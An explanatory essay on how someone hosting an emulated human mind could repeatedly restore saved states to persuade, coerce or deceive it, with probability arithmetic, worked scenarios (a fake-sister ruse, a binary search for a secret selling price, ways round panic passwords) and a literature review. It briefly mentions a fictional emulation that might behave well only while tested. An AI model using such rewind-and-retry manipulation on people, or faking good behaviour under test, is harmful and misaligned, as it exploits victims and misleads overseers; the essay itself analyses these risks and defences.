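# Resetting an emulated mind to try again: persuasion, coercion and deception by repeated attempts

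## Emulated minds, saved states and the arithmetic of repeated attempts

A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical computer program that reproduces how one person's brain works, closely enough to think, remember and answer as that person would. Some authors call it an "em", "upload", "sim" or "digital person". The usual proposal is to scan a brain in very fine detail, use the scan to model how its parts interact, and run the model on a computer, with a simulated or robotic body to supply sights and sounds and carry out movements. Nobody has done this for a human being.

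An emulation would be software, so its host (whoever controls the computer it runs on) could save its complete state, let it run for an hour, then go back to the saved state and start again. The emulated person would remember nothing of that hour.

This matters to anyone who wants something from that person, such as a password or a signature. An attacker, who will often be the host, could try an argument, a threat or a lie, watch it fail, restore the saved state and try another. A living person would remember the earlier attempts, but the restored emulation would not. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described the attack and proposed a defence. How much the attacker gains can be worked out from a few facts about software and some elementary probability, even before an emulation exists.

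### What exists so far

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most recent full survey of the field, uses "emulation" only for a model that produces the same outputs as the original brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. The report takes this distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. An attacker's argument that works on the diary model may therefore not work on the diarist.

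Building an emulation takes two kinds of measurement. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living animal. After its death, they make a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. They fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the images, and people correct the errors. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

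The roundworm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for decades. Models that connect its nerves to a simulated body now reproduce some of its basic behaviours. But in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, doctoral student Davy Deng says attempts to emulate its brain activity have so far been unsuccessful, and concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information.

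Most of the recent news is about the fruit fly. In September 2026 an international team published the connectome, or wiring map, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which together have 166,700 neurons. According to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), it is the largest whole-brain connectome to date, and reconstructing it took 44 person-years of work.

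An earlier map, of a female fly's brain, already has a working model, described by Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It has 127,400 neurons, each a simple unit that adds up its inputs, leaks some of the total away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses in the map multiplied by a constant, which is the same for the whole brain and is the model's only free parameter.

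The fly model works better than one might expect. When the team switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis fired in every simulation. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in 1 simulation out of 100. They also activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and in living flies 10 of those did, as did 4 of the other 95.

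The model has large gaps too. Its neurons fire only when something drives them, so inhibiting an idle one changes nothing, which probably explains one of the model's wrong predictions. The model also leaves out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits behave.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain in the demonstration was a version of Shiu and colleagues' model. The new part was the link to a virtual body, and the company had not released it when the article appeared. The Russian article *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) reports that only the wiring and the number of contacts between cells were measured. Another model predicted the transmitters, and every neuron has the same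 threshold and time constant because nobody can measure these for each cell.

The male fly's map prompted hobbyists to make many videos in which virtual flies appeared to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". He examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and judged that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

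Beyond the fly, only fragments of brains have been mapped. The largest dense map of mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. McGovern's researchers expect a whole mouse map in another 10 to 15 years. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, one of the survey's co-authors thinks new methods could make one possible in about five years, for $100 million. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

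The main obstacle to emulating a human brain may be measurement rather than computing power. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports on a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, who argues that the limit is how completely anyone can measure one particular brain. Stanford announced a "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026, but scientists still have to collect the data, which they plan to do over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away", and the Asimov Press essay makes a similar guess.

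Nobody has direct evidence about how an emulated person would stand up to repeated attempts to persuade, coerce or deceive them. People can only reason from how software behaves and draw analogies with other things that can be reset.

### Saving, copying and restoring

At any moment, a running program is a collection of numbers in a computer's memory. For an emulation, these would include the voltage of every neuron, the strength of every connection, the signals in transit between cells, and any other variables in the model. A saved state is a complete record of those numbers. Restoring it means loading the numbers back and letting the program continue from there. The host can also copy the record like any other file and start ten or ten thousand emulations from it, each on its own machine.

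A saved state of an emulated human brain might take up something like 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would need 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or one to two terabytes in all, and the human figure applies the same rate to roughly 86 billion neurons. This extrapolation is crude because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation requires, and a more detailed emulation could need far more memory.

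Researchers already save and restore the models that exist. Shiu and colleagues ran their fly model in Brian 2, a program for simulating networks of neurons that has commands for storing and restoring a network. Models of nerve cells usually include some noise. According to the documentation of Brian 2's *restore function*, the program draws new random numbers each time by default, so two runs from the same saved state drift apart. But the user can also restore the state of the random number generator, and then the simulation continues exactly as it did before, noise included.

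This is possible because a computer's "random" numbers usually come from an algorithm that computes them one after another from a starting value, called the seed. Given the same seed, the algorithm produces the same sequence.

*Store and restore a network simulation*, a worked example in the manual of NEST, another neural simulator, shows both cases. The user runs a network of 2,500 neurons for one simulated second, then saves it. Two restarts from the saved file with the same seed give identical spike patterns, and a restart with a different seed gives a different pattern.

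An emulated mind restored to the same state, with the same input and the same random numbers, gives the same response. An attacker who repeats a failed attempt exactly will get the identical refusal every time. To get a different response, they can put a different argument to the mind at the same moment. They can also keep the argument and change the random numbers, in the hope that a slightly different train of thought leads to a different decision. This is likely to help only when the decision was close.

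Exact repetition is still useful to the attacker. In *Keeping multiple instances of the same simulation*, a thread on the Brian user forum, someone asks how to run one network twice with identical noise and add an input to only one copy. The reply is to use the same seed for both, or to restore a snapshot along with the state of the random number generator. An attacker who could do this with an emulated mind could change one word in a threat and know that any difference in the response came from that word, which is more control than any experimenter has had over a living subject.

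NEST's save feature stores only the parts of the network that the user names, and the manual warns that saving the complete state would be very difficult to implement. In the worked example, the reloaded network lacks the spikes that were in transit when the user saved it, so it behaves a little differently from the original run. The feature also does not work for simulations that NEST spreads over several processes, and emulating a human brain would surely need many machines.

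An incomplete record may not hinder the attacker much, because the restarts only need to begin from the same state, which need not exactly match where the original mind left off. Outside input is a greater difficulty. If the emulation receives a live news feed or random numbers from a physical device, the host has to record that input and play it back to get an exact repeat, and an attacker who isn't the host may be unable to do this.

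### The arithmetic

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, and that the tries are independent, so that one result tells the attacker nothing about the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − p. All of n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a person would refuse a request 999 times in 1,000, each try succeeds with probability p = 0.001. The chance of at least one success is about 9.5% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. At one minute per try, 5,000 tries take about three and a half days one after another, or five minutes on 1,000 copies running at once.

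The meaning of p depends on what the attacker varies between tries. If only the noise changes, p is the chance that this person, in this state, gives in to this particular argument. If the attacker holds the noise fixed and draws inputs at random from a large stock, each input always gets the same response, and p is the share of the stock that works.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it can be wrong in either direction when they aren't. If all the inputs are variations on one idea that the person firmly rejects, they tend to fail together, and the formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success. An attacker who learns from near misses, and moves towards whatever made the person hesitate, can have a much higher chance of success than the formula gives.

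Saved states reduce the number of attempts more when the attacker has to get through several stages. For example, an attacker might have to get the person, in turn, to keep talking, accept a false identity, believe there is an emergency, agree that the usual rules don't apply, and give up the password, with each of the five steps working 1 time in 20.

An attacker who has a 1 in 20 chance of success on each try, and who goes back to the beginning after every failure, needs 20 tries on average to get past the first step. Each attempt at the second step takes 21 tries on average, 20 to get past the first step and one at the second. Only one such attempt in 20 succeeds, so getting past two steps takes 20 × 21 = 420 tries. Three steps take 20 × 421 = 8,420, four take 168,420, and five take 3,368,420. In general, the average for k steps is (1/p^k − 1)/(1 − p), where p is the chance of success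 on each try. As a check, the probability of five successes in a row is 1 in 20^5, or 1 in 3.2 million, so the attacker needs about 3.2 million conversations on average. Nearly all of them end at the first step, so the total number of tries is only slightly higher.

If the attacker saves the state after every success and returns to it after a failure, each of the five steps takes 20 tries on average. The average total is 5 × 20 = 100 tries.

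At a minute per step, starting over after each failure takes more than six years of conversation, while saving after each successful step takes an hour and forty minutes. The gap widens with every further step because starting over multiplies the difficulties of the steps, while saving only adds them. A long conversation therefore gives much less protection than a person's many chances to grow suspicious and back out would suggest.

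Determinism gives the attacker most of this advantage even without intermediate saves. Suppose they have one saved state from the start and can also restore the random numbers. After a failure at step four, they restart, replay the three inputs that worked, get the same three responses, and try something new at step four. Replaying adds steps, but the average total is still only 290. The average is 3.4 million steps when successes can't be repeated at will, because the noise is new each time or because the target is an ordinary human being.

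A real conversation would be less tidy. A success at step two might leave the person in a mood that makes step three hopeless, so the attacker has to go back further than the last save. That raises the total number of attempts, but usually by far less than starting from scratch each time would.

### What the attacker needs

All of this depends on the attacker having a saved state, a way to recognise success, and some input that works.

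Someone with a saved state also needs a computer to run it on and the freedom to run it repeatedly. Otherwise they can't undo a failed first attempt, and the emulated person remembers it. Christiano's defence, a mind that can run only once from each state, is meant to prevent repeated runs.

An attacker who wants a password can easily recognise success by trying it. An honest opinion or a true confession is much harder to recognise, since a person under pressure may say whatever ends the pressure. When successes are rare, even a fairly accurate test can accept mostly false answers. Suppose 1 try in 1,000 produces the truth, and the attacker's test wrongly accepts 1 in 100 of the other answers. Then only about 1 in 11 of the accepted answers is true, and more tries don't improve that proportion. The five-step deception is harder still, because the attacker must be able to tell whether each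 step has worked. If they can't tell until the end, each of the 3.2 million conversations has to run through all five steps, for a total of 16 million steps.

Finally, the chance of success approaches certainty only if p is above zero. If nothing the attacker could present would move this person from this state, p is zero and no number of tries helps. Attackers won't usually know which case they are in. Suppose they think it equally likely that p is zero and that p is 0.001. Then their overall chance of success can't exceed 50%, however many times they try. After 5,000 failures, they should put the chance that p is 0.001 at about 0.7%. They might still suspect that p is one in a million, and 5,000 failures would be almost no evidence against that.

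## Persuading, threatening and deceiving a mind that forgets each attempt

Christiano describes the attack in a 2021 post, *Secure homes for digital people*, which is mostly about his defence. He imagines a digital person living in a "home", a program that encrypts the person together with their surroundings, so that whoever runs it can neither read the person's thoughts nor change them. An attacker can only send messages in and see what comes out. But on an ordinary computer they can do this many times from the same saved state. They could try "a billion different inputs", Christiano writes, until the person responds as they wish.

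The encrypted home helps explain why an attacker would use arguments, threats and lies. A host with full access to an emulation might prefer to edit it. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims about how humans and digital minds might live together, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) expect that someone could reprogram a digital mind's goals directly. But the host would need to know which of trillions of numbers to change, and trying different inputs doesn't require that knowledge. An attacker may also want something, such as a signature, that is only useful if it seems to come from the person.

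Christiano also points out that the mind only has to lower its guard once. Suppose an emulated accountant refuses to discuss her clients with strangers in 999 conversations out of 1,000. In the other one, the stranger mentions a friend of hers who has died, and she talks for a while about a client they all knew. The attacker saves the state at that moment and starts every later attempt with her already talking about a client. The worst outcome Christiano considers is that the person gives away their own source code, because the attacker can then run them without the home. He thinks rewinding makes it particularly plausible that an attacker could persuade them to do this, even if they have restricted themselves in advance, for example by giving up the ability to inspect their source.

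He also points out that the person may have revealed things in earlier runs that they no longer remember revealing. People protect secrets partly by keeping track of who knows what, and the accountant could badly underestimate what strangers know about her.

### Persuasion

When an argument fails to persuade a living person, later arguments are often less likely to work. *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* reports several experiments in which people who resisted a persuasive message became more certain of their original attitude. This happened only if they believed the message was strong and noticed that they had resisted it, and the added certainty affected how well they resisted later attacks. A persuader whose best argument fails may therefore be worse off than if they had said nothing.

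This extra certainty depends on people noticing their own resistance, so it's hard to see how it could survive if the host restores the emulation after each failure, erasing its memory of having resisted. The experiments involved living people, and nobody knows how large the effect would be over thousands of attempts.

Resetting a mind also erases its annoyance and suspicion. Someone who has heard four different reasons this week to move her savings will start to wonder why the caller is so keen. The restored accountant hears the fifth reason with no memory of the other four.

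Restoring the mind to an earlier state could work against a persuader who relies on friendship, familiarity or fatigue, because those build up only in a mind that remembers. But the attacker decides when to restore, so they can let a run continue while it goes well, save it, and go back only after a mistake. An emulated accountant might then remember three weeks of calls from someone tactful and interesting, because the attacker has erased every call that went badly.

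The attacker can also search for the right moment. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Emma, a fictional emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company rolls her back to earlier states whenever she tires, and tests which states suit which tasks. For many kinds of office work, she does best when she believes that she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. A host with 1,000 saved states of the accountant could similarly choose one from a day when she was lonely or in a hurry, and make the request then. With 1,000 ways of putting the request as well, there are a million combinations to try.

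An approach that works on one copy of a mind may then work on others. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could experiment on exact copies to find a mind's psychological vulnerabilities and perfect an attack to use on every copy. Copies that have lived apart for a year may respond quite differently, but an attacker would still much rather start with a script that worked on another copy of the accountant than with nothing.

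### Coercion

Threatening a living person is risky because they may go to the police, warn others or plan revenge, and once they have refused they may feel bound to go on refusing. An emulation that has had no contact with the outside can do none of this once the host restores it. The host can also bluff repeatedly without losing credibility. A living victim who calls a bluff learns that the threat was empty, but the restored emulation takes the next empty threat as seriously as the first.

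Baliga and Ely (2016), in *Torture and the Commitment Problem*, analyse mathematically why coercing a living person for information works less well than people expect. In each period of their model, an interrogator demands information and threatens torture. The suspect either gives up something the interrogator can check, such as the location of a bomb, or is tortured. Torture also has a downside for the interrogator, and he can't commit to a plan in advance.

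This gives the interrogator two problems. If the suspect talks, the interrogator learns that he is informed and has good reason to press for more, so nobody should believe a promise to stop. If the suspect stays silent, each silent period makes it more likely that he knows nothing. Torturing someone who knows nothing only does harm, so the interrogator eventually gives up, and an informed suspect who realizes this has good reason to keep quiet. Baliga and Ely prove that there is a limit to how many periods a suspect must resist before the interrogator stops, and that this limit doesn't depend on how valuable the information is. As the periods get shorter, the value of torture to the interrogator shrinks towards zero.

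Their model has no interrogator who can restore the suspect to an earlier state, so it applies to emulations only by analogy. But the suspect reasons about what will happen next, which requires no memory of earlier torture, so an emulation could reason the same way in every run.

The analogy with interrogation is weakest on the reasons to stop. Baliga and Ely's interrogator stops because continuing means moral repugnance, risking prosecution, and tying up staff and cells that he could use for another suspect. On a private computer, nobody may ever find out, and each attempt uses only computing time, so a host without scruples could go on far longer than any interrogator. Baliga and Ely also consider handing the work to a specialist who likes torturing and so never gives up. An informed suspect then talks, since silence won't end the torture. But the specialist also tortures in every period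 in which he isn't extracting information, and over a long enough interrogation his employer does worse than without him.

In the model, the suspect never reveals much at once, because that would be worse for him than the torture he faces in that period. Restoring a mind also gets around this limit, because a host could take the information in small pieces, one per run, and each time the mind would think it was making its first small concession. Suppose the accountant's savings depend on a 12-word recovery phrase. She might give up one word to end a threat, knowing it is useless alone. If the host keeps asking for any one word, she will probably give the same one each time, so he has to ask for the others by position, and that could make her wonder what has happened to the rest.

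Baliga and Ely find that money works better than torture when the interrogator can't commit himself for long, because paying a little at a time for each new piece of information suits both sides. A host could get the information for nothing. He could reward the accountant with something inside the computer, such as a pleasanter room or an hour's talk with a friend's emulation, and then restore her to her earlier state, so that he keeps the information and she loses the reward.

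The discarded runs may still matter morally. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, and that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal. On that view, 5,000 one-minute threats produce more than 83 hours of fear, although the surviving emulation remembers none of it. This would largely hold even if exact repeats added no new experience, because an attacker who varies the threat each time isn't producing exact repeats.

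Bradley and Saad say the company also wrongs Emma in other ways, including by deceiving her and destroying her copies. They allow that a person may survive having their memory erased, but say that deleting a copy leaves no remnant of that person. It isn't obvious whether discarding a run is more like erasing a memory or deleting a copy. If the accountant continues in the restored emulation, she has lost an hour, but if each run is a separate person, the attacker has ended thousands of short lives. In the second case he can't make amends by being kind to the survivor, because, as Bradley and Saad argue about compensation in general, a gift to one person doesn't repair a wrong to another.

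### Deception

A lie that fails on a living person usually ends the attempt, because she hangs up and warns her family. An attacker who can restore an emulated mind from a saved state loses only one run, and he can learn from what the mind said when it caught the lie.

Suppose he pretends to be the accountant's sister. In the first run she is a little doubtful and asks what they used to call their father's boat. He doesn't know, and she ends the call. He restores her and poses as someone writing about the harbour where she grew up, and after some friendly questions she tells him that the boat was the *Pelican*. In the third run he is the sister again and can answer the question about the boat. If the random noise in the emulation and his words are the same as in the first run, she is certain to ask it again. Otherwise she may ask something else, and he repeats the process.

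Security questions work because an impostor doesn't know in advance what they will be, or has only one chance to answer. Restoring the emulation removes both protections. The accountant's objections also help the attacker improve his story. If she says in one run that her sister can't be calling from a hospital in Leeds because she's in Lisbon until Friday, he can claim in the next run that the call is from Lisbon. After 200 runs, the attacker may know her better than most of her friends do, while she has no memory of him.

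The accountant's best defence is something that the attacker can't learn by talking to her. In Christiano's home, the person has private storage and can check digital signatures, so the sister could sign her messages with a secret key. The attacker then has to steal the key from the sister or get the accountant to accept an unsigned message. He could pose as the sister, say she has lost her phone, and try as many versions of that excuse as he likes.

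A host who controls everything the emulation sees and hears can tell much larger lies. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company often tricks Emma into thinking she has escaped into the real world. It gives her apparent chances to copy herself, change her own goals or kill her enemies, and if she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. The story is a thought experiment about making an emulation safe, and the company can edit Emma as well as restore her, so it isn't evidence of how often such tricks would succeed. It does illustrate why a deceiver would want to restore an emulation, since if Emma remembered seeing through one false escape, she might doubt every later one, including a real one.

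Large lies are also harder to keep consistent. A false hospital needs doctors, a street outside and a plausible answer when the accountant asks to call someone else. The encrypted home would prevent some of this deception, since the person controls their surroundings there. But Christiano concedes that even in the home, someone who can be rewound can't trust the basic nature of their reality.

### Finding a private minimum price

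Someone who can restore a mind can also get something from it without lying or threatening, by repeatedly asking an ordinary question. Suppose the accountant owns a share in a small firm and would sell it for $312,450 or more, a figure she has told nobody. The buyer knows only that her minimum is a whole number of dollars between 1 and 1,048,576 (2^20).

He offers her $524,288, half of the maximum. She accepts, so her minimum is no higher than that. He restores her and offers $262,144, which she refuses. He restores her again and offers $393,216, halfway between the two, and she accepts. In the next two runs she accepts $327,680 and refuses $294,912. After five runs he knows her minimum is above $294,912 and at most $327,680. Each run halves the number of possible values, so after 20 runs only one is left. In run 21 he offers that amount, $312,450. She accepts, believing it is the first offer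 anyone has made.

If the share is worth $800,000 to him, any price between $312,450 and $800,000 would leave both of them better off. If they had split the difference, she would have received about $556,000. Compared with that split, the 20 discarded conversations have moved almost $244,000 from her to him.

The same search works badly on someone who remembers. Researchers have studied it with the roles reversed, in markets where a seller makes repeated offers to one buyer to learn the most that the buyer will pay. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) examines a seller who halves the range each time. By refusing a single price that they would gladly have paid, the buyer can bring later prices below half of what the goods are worth to them. The accountant could use the same tactic by refusing the first offer of $524,288. The buyer would conclude that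 her minimum was higher than that, so all his later offers would be at least $211,838 above her true minimum.

By lying in this way, she gives up a good offer in the hope of better ones later. In *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020), a survey of this research, the cost of a lie is the gap between the price and the buyer's true value, and more impatient buyers give later rounds less weight. One theorem in the survey shows that, for some distribution of the buyer's values, the seller loses at least a twelfth of the sum of the weights over all rounds. If the buyer is patient, this sum keeps growing and the seller can't learn the right price quickly enough. If the buyer gives later rounds almost no weight, the sum stays small and this minimum loss doesn't protect the buyer. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) contains a related result that a seller gains nothing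 by basing prices on past behaviour if the buyer looks ahead and can respond strategically.

Restoring the accountant makes her behave like the impatient buyer, however patient she is. She sees one offer per run and thinks that refusing it means giving up more than $200,000 for nothing. Her refusal would raise the offers in later runs, but she has no reason to consider this unless she suspects that there are later runs. The market research assumes that the other side knows the game is being repeated, and the accountant doesn't know this.

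The figure of 20 runs assumes that her answers are consistent and that her minimum is fixed. If she gave the wrong answer one time in ten, the buyer would get through all 20 steps without an error only about 12% of the time. He could make each offer nine times, with fresh noise, and go by the majority. That would take 180 runs and get all 20 steps right about 98% of the time. Her errors wouldn't be spread so evenly, though. She would refuse $10 every time, accept $1 million every time, and waver somewhere around $300,000, so he might learn a range of a few thousand dollars rather than an exact figure.

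The search can go more seriously wrong if the offer itself changes her minimum. If a stranger opens with $524,288, she may suspect that he knows something about the firm that she doesn't, so she might refuse that offer but accept $320,000. The buyer would wrongly conclude that her minimum was above $524,288 and search only higher prices. He would have to try prices one by one instead, which takes about 1,050 runs in steps of $1,000.

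A seller whose answers vary between runs can be even better for the buyer than a consistent one. If the accountant would accept $250,000 one time in 1,000, perhaps because she is briefly worried about money, he can get that answer in 1,000 tries on average and save another $62,450. His target becomes the lowest price she would ever accept, even if she would normally refuse it.

### What the agreement is worth as evidence

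Suppose a lawyer outside the computer sees a recording of the final conversation, in which the accountant reads the contract, asks sensible questions and signs. Everything in the recording is genuine. The lawyer wants to know whether the accountant really wanted to sell at $250,000.

Suppose the lawyer initially thinks two possibilities are equally likely: the emulation is content with the price and would say yes 99 times in 100, or she would say yes once in 1,000. If the host ran her only once, her agreement is strong evidence that she was content. If he could restore her after every refusal and show only the run that ended in yes, her agreement may be almost no evidence.

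| Runs the host could make | Chance of a yes if she accepts once in 1,000 | Probability, after seeing a yes, that she was content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 61% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 50.2% |

If the host could have made 5,000 runs, the lawyer learns almost nothing from the signed contract, because the host would have one to show in either case. Watching the recording more closely doesn't help, because in the run that the host kept, she did agree, for reasons that made sense to her at the time.

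This also hurts honest buyers. If the accountant regrets a fair sale, she can claim that the buyer searched for a weak moment, and he may have no way to prove that he ran her only once. Both would benefit from a guarantee that nobody can run her from the same state twice, which Christiano's single-timeline protections are meant to provide.

Without such a guarantee, the lawyer could ask for a complete record of the runs, but the host would supply it. The lawyer would do better to copy the saved state, put the offer to her in neutral words 100 times and count the answers. If she said yes 95 times, a single lapse couldn't explain her agreement. But the lawyer would be running her repeatedly too, and would need her permission. The test would also miss any deception from before the host saved the state. If he had lied to her a week earlier and convinced her that the firm was failing, she would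 say yes 95 times because of the lie.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect digital minds, even very capable ones, if someone has engineered the consent. Bradley and Saad make a similar point about surveillance. The company could shape Emma until she would agree to be watched, but consent that rests on earlier deception and brainwashing doesn't make the watching acceptable. One safeguard Bostrom and Shulman list is to let an earlier saved state of the mind examine later changes and their effects, then approve or veto them. Similarly, a copy of the accountant from before the negotiations could hear everything that happened and decide whether to confirm the contract. Someone other than the buyer would have to run that copy, or he could keep resetting it until it approved too.

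### Where the attack becomes expensive or fails

Each run takes computing time. A billion one-minute runs add up to about 1,900 years of emulated life, or a week on 100,000 machines that each run one copy at normal speed. If an hour of emulation cost $1, the whole search would cost almost $17 million. Loading the saved state of a human brain, roughly estimated at 1.3 petabytes, would take about 22 minutes at one terabyte per second. That is much longer than most arguments an attacker might want to test, although many machines could each load a part.

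These costs matter most when success is rare. An attacker who needs 1,000 runs on average will go ahead only if the prize is worth more than the runs cost. The price search takes only 21 conversations. At ten minutes each, they would cost a total of $3.50 at the same rate and save the buyer hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Interrogators of living people also have trouble recognising success. The blog post *The economics of torture (updated)* (2009) summarises the economist Roger Koppl's argument that torture yields reliable information only if the interrogators can recognise the truth and can credibly promise to stop once they hear it. Baliga and Ely assume that the interrogator can check the answers, but they still find that when he can't commit himself, both informed and uninformed suspects give false information.

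Unlike an ordinary interrogator, a host can ask the same question in 100 runs, with different wording and different noise, and compare the answers. Someone who remembers where the documents are will tend to name the same place whenever she gives in, while someone inventing a place may name a different one each time. But matching answers can still be false, and 100 of them are then no better evidence than one. A careful liar prepares one false answer and sticks to it, and an innocent person may keep settling on whatever the questions seem to suggest.

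An attacker can easily check a password by trying it, but resetting the emulation doesn't reset the bank's count of wrong attempts. If the bank locks the account after three, he gets only three guesses, however many times he runs the emulation. A password-protected file on his own computer has no such limit.

Some systems also accept false passwords on purpose. In *Panic Passwords*, Clark and Hengartner study schemes in which a person under threat enters a second password that appears to work but secretly raises an alarm or spoils the transaction. The simplest version, with one real password and one panic password, is easy to beat if the attacker only needs the real one to go through once, because he can force the victim to log in twice with different passwords. To stop a thief who can't stay long, Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account whenever someone uses two different passwords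 within a short time. For an attacker who can keep up the pressure indefinitely, they consider a scheme in which every password except the real one is a panic password, so the victim can keep inventing passwords that all seem to work.

An attacker with a saved state could force the accountant to reveal a password in run after run, but under this last scheme he would end up with a long list and no way to pick out the real one. Panic passwords only work, however, if the victim knows she is under threat. The attacker can instead restore her to an ordinary morning and show her a copy of the bank's login page, where she has no reason to enter anything but the real password. The scheme therefore protects her much better against coercion than against deception.

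Finally, even without memories of earlier runs, the mind may notice that something is wrong. The accountant may find it odd that a stranger's first offer is exactly $312,450, since the chance of guessing her secret figure is about one in a million. A sensible attacker would offer $315,000 to avoid suspicion. She may also wonder why a caller never hesitates, or why her clock is wrong. Bradley and Saad point out that Emma could realise she is being tested and then behave well only until the company released her. Similarly, if the accountant suspects a test, she may play along or lie, and the attacker may base his next attempts on what she told him.

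How much this protects her depends partly on when the host saved her. If she was already suspicious, she starts every run suspicious, and nothing he says in one run can reduce her suspicion in the next. If he has an older saved state from before anything seemed strange to her, he can restore that instead, but he loses any trust he has won since.

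## Stolen and restarted copies in the literature on brain emulation

Writers on brain emulation have long pointed out how much power a host would have over the person running on his computer. Few describe him using that power to make the same request many times. Apart from Christiano, those who come closest are Bostrom and Shulman, who mention perfecting an attack on exact copies, and Bradley and Saad, whose fictional company tests Emma, erases her memory and tests her again. The others mostly describe theft, copying, erasure and abuse. A few describe restarting a mind for quite different reasons, such as keeping a worker loyal or finding out what a defendant knew.

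### Stealing a copy

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) surveys the moral problems that emulation would raise for animals and people. He warns that anybody with access to the system could erase or change the data that make up an emulation and its mental states. The emulation's survival may also depend on hardware that it doesn't control, and it could suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) quotes this passage in arguing that emulations would need special protection.

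Sandberg's warning covers what someone could do to an emulation's data, but not attempts to persuade the emulation. An undetected copy is a saved state, though, so a thief only has to steal it once to be able to restart it for each new attempt.

Stealing a copy is also harder to notice than kidnapping. If someone kidnaps a living accountant, her family calls the police and her firm changes the locks. If someone copies an emulated accountant, she goes to work the next day as usual. Nobody looks for her, and she has no reason to change her passwords, so whatever the thief gets out of the copy is likely to remain useful for weeks.

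The economist Robin Hanson discusses theft at greater length in *The Age of Em* (2016), which assumes that emulations are cheap to make and uses standard results from economics and other sciences to predict what their society would be like. He thinks most emulations would fear "mind theft" because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. The investments would be partly in training, since it is profitable to train one copy well and then make many more. He expects mind theft to provoke great moral outrage, and thinks emulations would have many ways to prevent such theft.

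Of the victims' fears that Hanson lists, exposed secrets come closest to Christiano's attack, though the list doesn't explain how a thief would get the secrets out. Hanson also argues that slavery wouldn't be very profitable. Competition between copies would push almost all wages down to within about four times the cost of renting the hardware, so owning a worker would save little over hiring one.

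That argument doesn't apply to secrets. If an hour of emulation cost $1, the owner of a stolen worker could save at most about $3 an hour, or $250 over 83 hours. In that time, a thief could make 5,000 one-minute attempts to get a password out of her. The password might open an account holding $100,000, and competition between workers would not reduce that.

How often thieves would succeed depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) write in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger of emulation seems strongly connected to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over their computers' processing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal.

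One of their scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins". A post on a science fiction forum, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, recommends it as "intriguing and disturbing". The attacker they have in mind is someone breaking into computers, not someone trying to persuade a mind. But a persuader who isn't the host needs someone to break in and copy the emulation before he can start. If intruders always won, no emulation could assume that its saved states were private, and its only protection would be how it responded to whatever the thief tried.

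Eckersley and Sandberg also think it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Slow processors would hinder repeated attempts too. At a tenth of human speed, 5,000 one-minute attempts would take about 35 days on a single machine instead of three and a half. Slow processors would do much less to protect the accountant's secret minimum price, since 21 ten-minute conversations would still take only 35 hours.

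Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research and free software, provided that people can keep the computers secure. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, they think openness may make things worse. This condition seems right for repeated attempts, because publishing the emulation software would let more people check it for flaws but would also give anyone who had stolen a saved state the program needed to run it.

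### Going back to a save point

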